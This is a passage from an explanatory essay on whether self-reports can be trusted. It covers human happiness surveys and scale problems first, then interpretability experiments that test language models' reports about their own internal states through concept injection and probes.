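But perhaps you weren't wrong. The noise may not have felt unpleasant while you ignored it, and the silence may be pleasant only by contrast. Some philosophers think a feeling is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. On their view, a noise you are completely unaware of can't be unpleasant, because you can't want it to stop. Your relief fits both explanations, much as the patient's report of her injection fitted both of Dennett's.

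There is better evidence that people can fail to notice what is going on in their own minds. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* describes an experiment in which people read a text and tried to notice when their minds wandered. Experimenters also interrupted them now and then to ask whether they were zoning out. On more than 11% of these occasions, they were zoning out and hadn't noticed. The people who did this most often understood the text worst, so the lapses were real. But the experiment tested whether people notice mind-wandering, not moods, so it doesn't show how often they miss a mood.

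Errors in happiness ratings may cancel out in a large sample if some people overestimate their happiness and others underestimate it, but not if everyone makes the same mistake. For example, people in a noisy city may all give ratings that are too high if they have stopped noticing the traffic. Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, cites a finding that people do not adapt well to background noise, which is some evidence against this particular worry.

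People can also know what they feel and still misjudge how happy they are, if happiness is more than a feeling. Haybron thinks it includes more than conscious emotional states, according to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Skidelsky argues that happiness is partly a disposition. His example is Olga in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, who is miserable after her fiancé dies but is cheerful by nature and soon recovers. If she had filled in a questionnaire while grieving, she might have been right about her grief but too pessimistic about her happiness.

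### Remembered and momentary feelings

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman accepted that people can misremember how happy they have been. According to Skidelsky, he did not accept that they can be wrong about how happy they are right now.

Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). They asked 32 people to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is painful. In another trial, the same people did this with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant but less so. Of the 32, 22 (69%) said they would rather repeat the longer trial.

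The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one, plus another half-minute of it. Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end. Suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 at 14°C and falls to 6 by the end of the longer trial. The average is then 8 for the shorter trial and 7 for the longer one, so people remember the longer one as less bad.

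In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospitals. In one part of the study, 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and later judged how much pain there had been in total. Their judgements were related mainly to the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes, and little to how long the procedure had lasted.

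These studies concern minutes of pain. Someone who says how happy she is "these days" has to summarise weeks or months, and there is no reason to expect her memory to do better. Kahneman therefore suggested asking people every hour for several weeks how happy they are, and adding up the answers. Skidelsky objects that nobody has done this on a large scale, and that constantly asking people whether they are happy may make them less happy.

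Adding up pleasure or discomfort over time also requires more than a ranking. To compare a long mild pleasure with a short intense one, a researcher needs to know how intense each was relative to a zero point. The cold-water experiment avoids this problem because the longer trial is worse if the extra half-minute is at all unpleasant.

### Checking the answers against something else

Skidelsky thinks people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness in general, though not infallible. People who rate themselves as happier also smile more often and have more electrical activity in the left side of the forebrain. Residents of American states with more sunshine, shorter commutes and less crime rate themselves as happier.

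The brain activity is weak evidence on its own, because researchers need some other reason to think that it accompanies happiness and not just a tendency to give cheerful answers. Smiling and living in pleasant conditions are more convincing, because they are among the signs by which people ordinarily recognise happiness. But Skidelsky argues that if these signs are our reason for trusting the surveys, the surveys can't overturn most of what we already believe on the basis of the signs.

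Skidelsky compares happiness surveys with early thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with how hot things felt. They could then use thermometers to detect smaller differences, and to correct someone who thought a cool object was warm because their hand had just been in ice water. If the readings had usually disagreed with touch, nobody would have had a reason to think thermometers measured temperature. On this view, happiness surveys can make common sense more precise. One of his examples is a survey finding that unemployment lowers happiness by 20% more than divorce does. Such a comparison depends heavily on how people use the scale.

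### From a feeling to a number

A reporting function is the rule by which someone turns an underlying state into an answer on a scale. If it is linear, each step on the scale stands for the same difference in happiness, so going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. But the usual question also allows someone to use the scale more like the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each step represents a tenfold increase.

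The shape of the reporting function can determine which of two groups seems happier. Suppose three people in each group answer a question with the options 1 (not too happy), 2 (pretty happy) and 3 (very happy). Everyone in the first group answers 2, and the people in the second group answer 1, 3 and 3. The second group has the higher average, 2.33 compared with 2. If we instead score the options as 0, 5 and 6, which keeps them in the same order, the first group has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.

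| | Answers | Mean when scored 1, 2, 3 | Mean when scored 0, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Second group | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 4 |

The second group is happier on average with the first scoring, but the first group is happier with the second. If we can learn only the order of people's feelings from their answers, both scorings are equally legitimate. This problem can arise even if all six people know precisely how happy they are.

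Less unequal steps can also reverse the averages. The second group has one person a step below "pretty happy" and two people a step above it, so the first group has the higher average whenever the lower step is more than twice as large as the upper one. The medians stay in the same order however we score the answers, because the middle person says "very happy" in the second group and "pretty happy" in the first. But a median doesn't show how unhappy the unhappiest person is, which governments often want to know.

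### How general the problem is

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) proves that this kind of reversal is almost always possible when a survey offers only a few answers, so researchers can't rank groups by average happiness without strong additional assumptions.

Suppose each answer on a happiness survey covers a range of happiness, and happiness follows a bell curve in each of two groups. The first group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second group is happier on average, but the first is more spread out, so it has more very happy people and more very unhappy ones. Now suppose each person's true happiness is instead *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of their original value. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answer, but the first group is now happier on average,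 with a mean of about 4.5 compared with 3.8 for the second. We can't tell from the survey which description is right.

A distribution of the second kind is called log-normal. According to Bond and Lang, whether researchers conclude that men have become happier relative to women depends on whether they choose a normal or a log-normal distribution. So does whether they conclude that happiness increased among families in Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped people leave poor neighbourhoods. The choice also affects whether they find evidence for the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth doesn't make a country happier in the long run.

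The result includes the words "almost always" because two groups with bell curves of exactly the same width would keep their order, though estimated widths are hardly ever exactly the same in large samples. The proof allows any reporting function that keeps people in order, however strange. If researchers could show that people use scales in a roughly linear way, most of the reversals might not matter.

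### When a result can reverse

Some results hold however the answers are rescored. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) showed in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that rescoring can reverse a result only if the difference between the groups changes direction along the scale.

In the example, the second group is behind at the lower step, because only two thirds of it answer at least 2, while everyone in the first group does. It is ahead at the upper step, because two thirds of it answer 3 and nobody in the first group does. Making the lower step larger gives more weight to the step where the second group is behind. If the second group had answered 2, 3 and 3 instead, it would be level at the lower step and ahead at the upper one, and no rescoring could put it behind.

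Kaiser and Vendrik apply this to the Easterlin paradox, using American surveys from 1973 to 2006 with the same three options. They estimate that when national income per person increases 2.7-fold, the share of people who say "very happy" falls by about 5.4 percentage points and the share who say "not too happy" falls by about 2.5. Average happiness then falls slightly if the steps between options are equal, but rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

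They think such a ratio might be plausible. But even if the upper step were zero, the increase in happiness would not be statistically significant. The decrease with equal steps isn't significant either, so these data are weak evidence of whether happiness rose or fell. Bond and Lang did find significant reversals in the same data, mainly because they allowed happiness to vary with income among people who give the same answer.

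A policy could make a few people happy enough to change their answer from 2 to 3, while making everyone else slightly less happy without changing their answers. The average answer would rise, but average happiness might fall, and no test that uses only the answers could detect the fall.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people to choose a whole number and then mark where they were within that number. If people who give the same answer differ in ways that matter, using the finer ratings should change the estimated effects of income, unemployment and so on. The estimates hardly changed, and they found a problem in only two of 42 comparisons. But this check relies on people being able to place themselves within a single point on the scale, and on the finer scale being linear.

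### How unequal the steps are

To decide which rescorings are reasonable, Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how far a reporting function departs from linearity. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten steps. They divide the standard deviation of the step sizes by the largest standard deviation possible for steps with the same total length. The result, which they call the cost *C*, is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale.

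For instance, suppose the five lower steps are each 1.45 and the five upper steps are each 0.55. The standard deviation is 0.45 and the largest possible one is 3, so *C* is 0.15. On a three-point scale, *C* is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. Scoring the answers as 0, 5 and 6 gives a *C* of 4/6, or 0.67, and the least unequal steps that could reverse the result in that example have a *C* of just over 0.33.

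Kaiser and Lepinteur then estimated *C* in four ways with a sample of 1,268 people in the United Kingdom:

- They asked everyone about their life satisfaction, but told half of them to treat the steps as equal. They then matched the two halves by rank. If the lowest fifth of one half answered 5 or less and the lowest fifth of the other answered 4.6 or less, for example, an ordinary 5 would correspond to a linear 4.6. This gave a *C* of 0.105.
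- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, and later asked for their height in feet and inches. *C* was 0.111.
- They did the same for weight, and *C* was 0.151.
- They explained what unequal steps would mean and had people set sliders to show how they used the satisfaction scale. About 42% said their steps were equal, and the average *C* was 0.105.

Results differed by method on which steps were larger, but no method showed a large departure from linearity. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore consider reporting functions plausible if *C* is at most 0.15 and unlikely if it is above 0.30.

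Each method has a weakness. People may rate height more evenly than satisfaction because height is visible and often compared. The first method assumes that people can follow the instruction. Someone who can't tell whether two differences in satisfaction are equal may answer as she would have anyway, and the method would then count her as using the scale linearly. The sliders require further self-knowledge, because people must know their own reporting functions. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, a study of long interviews with 100 people in the United Kingdom, found that people rarely described their use of the scale as linear.

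There is some independent evidence from behaviour that the steps on the scale are equal. In research cited by Kaiser and Lepinteur, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings of their jobs, relationships and homes with whether they later left them. The probability of leaving changed by about the same amount with each step on the scale. This suggests that the steps are equal if the probability of leaving is proportional to dissatisfaction. But people may put up with a slightly bad job for years and leave quickly once it becomes unbearable.

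### Why signs are sturdier than sizes

Kaiser and Lepinteur re-analysed 28,513 estimates from 72 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. For each estimate, they searched for the smallest departure from linearity that would reverse its sign, turning an association with more happiness into one with less. About 60% of the estimates could reverse if nothing was assumed about the answers except their order. About 18% could reverse with a *C* below 0.15.

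The 20% is the share of estimates for which at least one plausible reporting function gives the opposite sign. A different function may be correct, so 20% isn't the share of published conclusions that are likely to be wrong. Most of the estimates are also for background factors, such as age or marital status, that the original papers controlled for without printing the results. The main findings reversed less often, and a plausible reversal was almost never possible for those that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

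The cutoff is stricter for short scales, however. At a *C* of 0.15, half the steps on a scale from 0 to 10 can be 2.6 times as large as the others, but on a three-point scale one step can be only 1.35 times as large as the other. The tipping point for the Easterlin paradox, a ratio of 2.11, therefore has a *C* of 0.36 and counts as unlikely. But Kaiser and Vendrik say that people seem to depart further from linearity when they have as few as three options. Kaiser and Lepinteur propose an adjustment for scale length but don't use it in their main analysis, where 27% of the estimates come from four-point scales. The share of estimates that could plausibly reverse may therefore be somewhat higher than 20%.

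Relative sizes are much less secure. Suppose that on a three-point scale, losing a job lowers the share of people who answer at least 2 by 20 percentage points, and the share who answer 3 by 10 points. Doubling a person's income raises these shares by 5 and 10 points. To find the effect on average happiness, we multiply each change by the size of the step and add the results:

| Lower step | Upper step | Effect of losing a job | Effect of doubled income | Size of the first relative to the second |
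|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.20 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.40 | +0.25 | 1.6 |

Losing a job lowers happiness and extra income raises it in every row. This would be true for any step sizes, because each effect has the same direction at both parts of the scale. But job loss has more of its effect at the bottom and income has more at the top, so their relative importance depends on the step sizes. In this example, the ratio of their effects could be anywhere between 1 and 4.

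Estimates from real data vary even more. In studies that compared different people at one time, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployment had an average effect 2.37 times as large as a one-unit fall in the logarithm of household income. Plausible reporting functions gave ratios from 1.32 to 3.29. Because the income scale is logarithmic, unemployment is as bad as living on about a quarter of one's household income at the lowest ratio, and about a twenty-seventh at the highest. In studies that followed the same people over time, the ratio ranged from 3.23 to 9.14.

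So surveys can provide good evidence that unemployment makes people unhappy, but much weaker evidence about how much money would compensate them. They are also weak evidence that unemployment is, say, 20% worse than divorce, since a modest change in the size of the steps between answers might remove or reverse a difference that small. Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar risks of reversal in the ratings economists use to measure trust, political preferences and willingness to take risks.

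### One person's seven and another's

All these calculations assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, calls this comparability and distinguishes it from linearity, which means that the steps on a scale are equal. He likens a scale with unequal steps to a crooked measuring stick. Two people's scales can also be linear but not comparable, like straight sticks of different lengths.

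Suppose Ana thinks of 10 as the happiest anyone could be, and Ben thinks of it as how he feels in a very good week. They may be equally happy even if Ana answers 6 and Ben answers 9. If such differences are random, they will mostly cancel out when researchers average thousands of answers. But they won't if people in one country tend to answer like Ana and people in another like Ben. Skidelsky mentions the suggestion that the English use the word "happy" more lightly than Poles use its Polish counterpart, which could make the English seem happier than they are.

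Plant argues that we should nevertheless expect people to use scales in similar ways. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that conversation is cooperative. Someone who says "7 out of 10" wants the listener to understand her, and knows that the listener has to guess what she means. She therefore has a reason to use the scale in the most obvious way, with equal steps and with end points that other people would also choose. Plant names his account after Grice and the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate.

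The argument is stronger for the steps than for the end points. Equal steps are an obvious choice, but 10 could have several obvious meanings: the best life imaginable, the best life the person could realistically have, or the happiest she has ever been. Plant accepts that an argument about what would be rational doesn't prove that people answer that way.

He also reviews the evidence and concludes that large departures from linearity or comparability are unlikely. Small ones are possible, but he thinks they would change few conclusions. At worst, researchers might have to reverse the usual comparison between men and women and slightly rearrange the ranking of countries. He adds that researchers who knew how people's scales differed could correct for the differences.

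*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* supports the view that the scales measure satisfaction, but also reports systematic departures from linearity and comparability. Many people never use the top of the scale. A woman who treats 8 as the highest answer anyone should give can't report an improvement once she has answered 8, while her neighbour, who is no more satisfied, might answer 10. A hundred interviews can't show how much this changes the averages for a whole country.

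### The same answer years apart

Researchers can avoid some of these differences by following the same people over time. If Ana always answers lower than Ben, comparing her answers with her earlier ones removes the difference. This works only if she keeps using the scale the same way, and the interviews suggest that a major shock can change what the points mean to someone.

Fabian (2022), in *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction scale data*, calls such a change scale norming. Suppose Omar's satisfaction with his life is 70 on some underlying scale, and he thinks of 100 as the best life he could have, so he answers 7 out of 10. Then an accident leaves him disabled. His satisfaction falls to 49, and he now thinks of 70 as the best life he could have. Since 49 is seven tenths of 70, he answers 7 again.

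A researcher who saw only the two answers might conclude that Omar had adapted, meaning that his satisfaction had fallen and then returned to 70. Fabian distinguishes scale norming from adaptation and from a change of reference point. An example of the latter is that Omar might start comparing himself with other patients instead of with his old friends, and really feel more satisfied with his life as a result. With scale norming, he feels worse than before but still answers 70.

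Omar may not be able to tell which of these happened, like Dennett's coffee tasters, who couldn't be sure whether the taste or their standards had changed. His answer gives only the ratio between his satisfaction and what he counts as the best possible life, so he would answer 7 again if his satisfaction were 35 and the best possible life were 50.

Researchers can check whether Omar's use of the scale has changed by describing a fictional person's life and asking him to rate it before and after his accident. If he rates the same life higher the second time, he is probably using the scale differently, unless the accident has changed what he values in a life. They can also ask him, without using numbers, whether he is more satisfied now than before the accident. That avoids the changing scale, but he has to remember how satisfied he used to be.

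## Experiments on language models' reports about themselves

Researchers can look inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, whereas nobody can look inside Omar to see whether his satisfaction really fell from 70 to 49. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It puts each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and compare them with what the model says about itself. They can also change the activations and rerun the conversation with everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a patient who has just had an injection.

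Researchers often use a simple tool called a probe to measure a property of a model from its activations. For example, they might record the activations while the model writes cheerfully and again while it writes gloomily, then subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one to get a direction. The further the activations lie along this direction in a later conversation, the higher the model's cheerfulness score.

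A probe may respond to cheerful words in the conversation rather than to anything about the model, so if a model's rating disagrees with the probe, either may be wrong. These experiments also don't show that language models feel anything. Scores labeled "happiness" or "belief" measure features of a calculation, and a model could report those features accurately whether or not it has any experiences.

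### What an outsider could work out

Nisbett and Bellows compared what people said about their own judgements with what outsiders guessed. Researchers now apply the same test to language models. A model has privileged access to something about itself if it has information that an outsider with the same text and the same record of its behaviour would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which you feel yourself but other people have to infer from your face, words or physiological measurements.

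A model can report a fact about itself correctly by inferring it from its own text. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work showing that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

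Felix Binder and colleagues had a more positive result, finding that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that this may be privileged access, but they don't think it is enough for introspection, because the model may just run the calculation it would have run anyway, much as you might find out what you would order by imagining reading the menu. They think introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent something about its own state, such as "I guessed that answer".

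### Injected concepts

Researchers can test a model's reports about itself by adding something to its activations, because they know what they added and someone who reads only the text doesn't. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

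Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model named the right concept and, before mentioning it, said that it noticed something. The order matters because a model that has already started talking about the concept could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When he injected nothing, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

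Models usually didn't detect weak injections. Very strong ones dominated the answer, so a model injected with "poetry" might write about poetry and ignore the question. Lindsey got the most successes at strengths of 2 and 4 on his scale. Even at these strengths, Opus 4.1 detected some concepts and missed others, so there was no single threshold above which it always detected an injection.

The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only two of its 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

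In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model replied that it was an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before that point, it accepted the word as its own. It therefore seems to have checked its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen either didn't check their earlier choice in this way or had forgotten it.

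### An injection or an odd prompt

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection. A model could therefore have given the right answers by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

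Singh and colleagues tested open models, whose activations anyone can study. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could choose only between "injection" and "nothing", they detected many of the injections and gave few false alarms on ordinary trials. ("70B" means 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.) But both models also answered "injection" to the obsession prompts. With "a change to the prompt" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three.

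This shows that detecting injections isn't enough to establish that a model knows about changes to its activations in particular, but the model may still know something about its own state. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could represent its state correctly without knowing how it got there. Similarly, a woman who suddenly feels anxious may be right that she is anxious, even if she can't tell whether coffee or the news caused it.

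Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on the Claude model that Lindsey used, which might have done better than the models they tested. One of Lindsey's other experiments gives some evidence that it would have. He injected a concept while a model was reading an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models he tested could name the concept more often than chance when he asked about their thoughts, and could still copy out the sentence when he asked for that instead. But he didn't ask them to distinguish an injection from a strange instruction.

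### Noticing without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They recorded separately how often a model reported an injection and how often it named the right concept, and found that the models could detect an injection without identifying the concept.

At the best layer, Qwen said it noticed 53.9% of the injections, but it never named more than 13.9% of them correctly at any layer. Llama noticed up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%. Neither model claimed to notice anything in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. (Lindsey's 20% includes only answers that named the concept, so Qwen's 53.9% doesn't mean that it outperformed Claude.)

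"Apple" was the most common wrong answer from both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. Qwen's other wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, one would expect their wrong answers to be related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up reasons for their choices.

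A second experiment supports this explanation. Just before asking about injections, the researchers inserted the concept's name, such as "Bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it for no reason. This made the models more likely to name the right concept, but had less effect on whether they detected an injection. For Qwen, the rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of detection by up to 11.4.

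Some of the noticing may not be genuine either. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At a setting where Qwen did well, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It noticed real injections more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the noticing is genuine.

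They also found that the models' answers contained less information than their activations. Researchers can use a model's middle layers to estimate which word it is likely to output. In injection trials where the models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection, but later layers reduced them. Like Maya with a strict criterion, a model may answer "no" even though some of its layers detected the injection.

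None of these experiments asked a model how strong an injection was, but Ely Hahami and colleagues came closer to that question. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reports that they found models have partial access to the strength of an internal state but not to its source. That would be further evidence that a system can know something about how strong a state is without knowing what the state is or why it occurred.

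Detection also depends on a model's size. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models on two tasks that a model couldn't pass just by tending to say yes. The 1B models did no better than chance. The ability appeared at 2B to 3B, and the larger models, up to 26B, were generally better.

Injections don't occur in ordinary use, so these findings may not apply to states that arise in a model by themselves. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components that detect injections also help a model report naturally arising signals. But it studied models after extra training in this kind of report, so its results are not evidence either way about whether models have privileged access without such training.

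### Known preferences

Researchers can give a language model a preference of known strength and then ask the model about it, whereas they can only estimate how much a person wants something. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, which determined how much each feature of an option counted. The models could report these weights accurately without having been told them. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement partly carried over to other kinds of decisions.

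Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method to find out what makes such reports accurate. They trained models from the Qwen3 family to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For example, a model might have to choose between two hotels for Prometheus, given each hotel's distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise level and age. The value of a hotel to Prometheus is

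*U(x)* = Σ *pᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *pᵢ* is the weight of feature *i*, from −100 to 100. The fraction shows where the hotel falls in the range for that feature. Suppose noise levels run from 30 to 50 decibels and noise has a weight of −80. A hotel at 45 decibels is three quarters of the way up the range, so its noise lowers its value by 60.

The training examples showed only which hotel Prometheus would choose. Atkinson and colleagues then used 16 of each model's choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. They also asked the model 24 times how much weight it gave each feature, and averaged the answers. They asked in separate conversations, so the model couldn't work out its answers by looking back at its choices. The hotels' features were certain, so the researchers didn't have to separate credences from desires, as someone watching Nora's choices would have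 to.

The researchers measured the accuracy of the model's reports by the correlation between the weights it reported and the weights in its choices. Early in training, the 32B model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the weights the researchers had installed, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so the reports had become much more accurate without any training in reporting. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate, and those of the 4B and 8B models correlated negatively with their choices.

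A correlation of 0.83 still allows large errors. Here is an invented example with a correlation of 0.84:

| | Distance from centre | Room size | Guest rating | Noise | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in choices | −40 | 70 | 100 | −80 | −20 |
| Weight reported | 10 | 30 | 90 | −60 | −70 |

This model correctly reports that guest ratings matter most and that noise is bad. But it also reports a slight preference for being far from the centre, though its choices show the opposite, and it wrongly reports that a hotel's age matters more than noise. The correlation also ignores errors of scale, since a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1. In the real experiment, some of the error may come from the researchers' estimates of the weights, which are based on only 16 choices.

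### What accurate reports look like inside

Atkinson and colleagues compared the 32B model from early in its training, when its reports were inaccurate, with the same model later. Training had added small adjustments to each layer, which they removed one layer at a time. The removals that affected the model's choices and reports were five or six layers closer to the start in the later model than in the earlier one. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for later layers to put it into words.

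One experiment used a 14B model whose reports about itself were inaccurate after ordinary training. When training was limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Of two Gemma 4 models that were also trained, only the larger one, at 31B, gave accurate reports, and it too stored its preferences in early layers.

An accurate report might still have nothing to do with how a model chooses. To look for a common cause, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They estimated how much each part of a model's adjustments contributed to its choices and how much it contributed to its reports, then scored the similarity of the two patterns from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters' scores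 had a standard deviation of 0.26, so one that fell one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. The measure therefore distinguishes the two groups but isn't a reliable test of any one model.

Because the weights were random, common sense wouldn't have helped an outsider guess them, whereas it helped Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders guess what makes an applicant seem intelligent. An outsider could still have estimated the weights from enough of the model's choices, as the researchers did. Singh and colleagues note that the models in these experiments may also be recalling stored knowledge of their preferences rather than monitoring a decision as they make it. People usually rely on stored knowledge too when they say, for example, that they hate noisy hotels.

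### Two conflicting answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied belief by asking models questions with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The researchers wanted to measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's calculation as it reasoned.

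The researchers took the activations from one point in the model's reasoning and inserted them into a new run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They repeated this for many points and layers, and defined an answer's dominance as the share of these at which it was present. Dominance is like a credence in some ways. The dominant answer was usually the one the model went on to give, and strengthening the weaker answer in the activations shifted the final answer towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. But when only two rival answers are possible, their dominances don't have to add up to 1, as credences in them would.

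The difference between the two answers changed when the prompt asserted something false. In Gemma 3 27B, the correct answer led by 0.45 without a false claim, and the false answer led by 0.35 with one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correct answer's lead fell from 0.61 to 0.21.

The team then tested whether the models could report these values. They sorted dominance into low, medium and high, showed a model 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new prompts. On the factual questions, it was right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On a second task, about which noun a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama did hardly better than chance. Even the best of these results shows very coarse self-knowledge, since the model often chose the wrong third of the scale.

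Singh and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could do as well as the models without access to the models' later calculations. They trained the classifiers on only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The table shows how often the models and the classifiers gave the right label on the factual questions.

| Dominance of | Model's own report | Classifier given two names |
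|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, Llama | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| False answer, Llama | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Correct answer, Gemma | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| False answer, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifiers did at least as well in every case, perhaps because a model's answers about famous places tend to be harder to change than its answers about obscure ones. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had only 30. Still, it shows that much of the information was in the names, so a model could have given these answers without using information about its own state.

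Singh and colleagues also re-examined a similar experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model had to predict labels that came from its own activations. The original labels were related to whether a sentence described something wrong, which anyone can judge by reading it. When Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. This result is stronger evidence than the classifiers' results because it doesn't compare systems that had different amounts of practice.

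Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected the false answer into Gemma's activations without changing the text, and the share of questions on which Gemma reported high dominance for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. A reader of the prompt couldn't have reproduced this result, so Gemma's reports depend on something inside it. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be basing its answer on how it represents the two names, which an injection would also change. The injection would then affect the report even if the model couldn't monitor its beliefs, just as first-order models of confidence need no separate monitor.

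### Rating a feeling from 0 to 9

Researchers have begun to ask language models to rate their own states with a number, as happiness surveys ask people to do. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes in eight models: three Llama models from 1B to 8B, four Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another program that played the user. Some conversations were about everyday topics, and others were about topics the researchers chose to produce particular states.

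They built probes for four states: wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was right now, and then removed the question so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produced a finer rating than a single digit and avoided the rounding that the participants in Grenoble had to do. For example, if a model gave a probability of 30% to 6 and 70% to 7, its rating was 6.7.

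The probes passed two checks. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, another model could tell which of two responses showed more of the state, such as happiness or focus, with a median accuracy of 82%. When they told a model to respond in the happiest way possible, or the equivalent for another state, the probe scores moved in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state.

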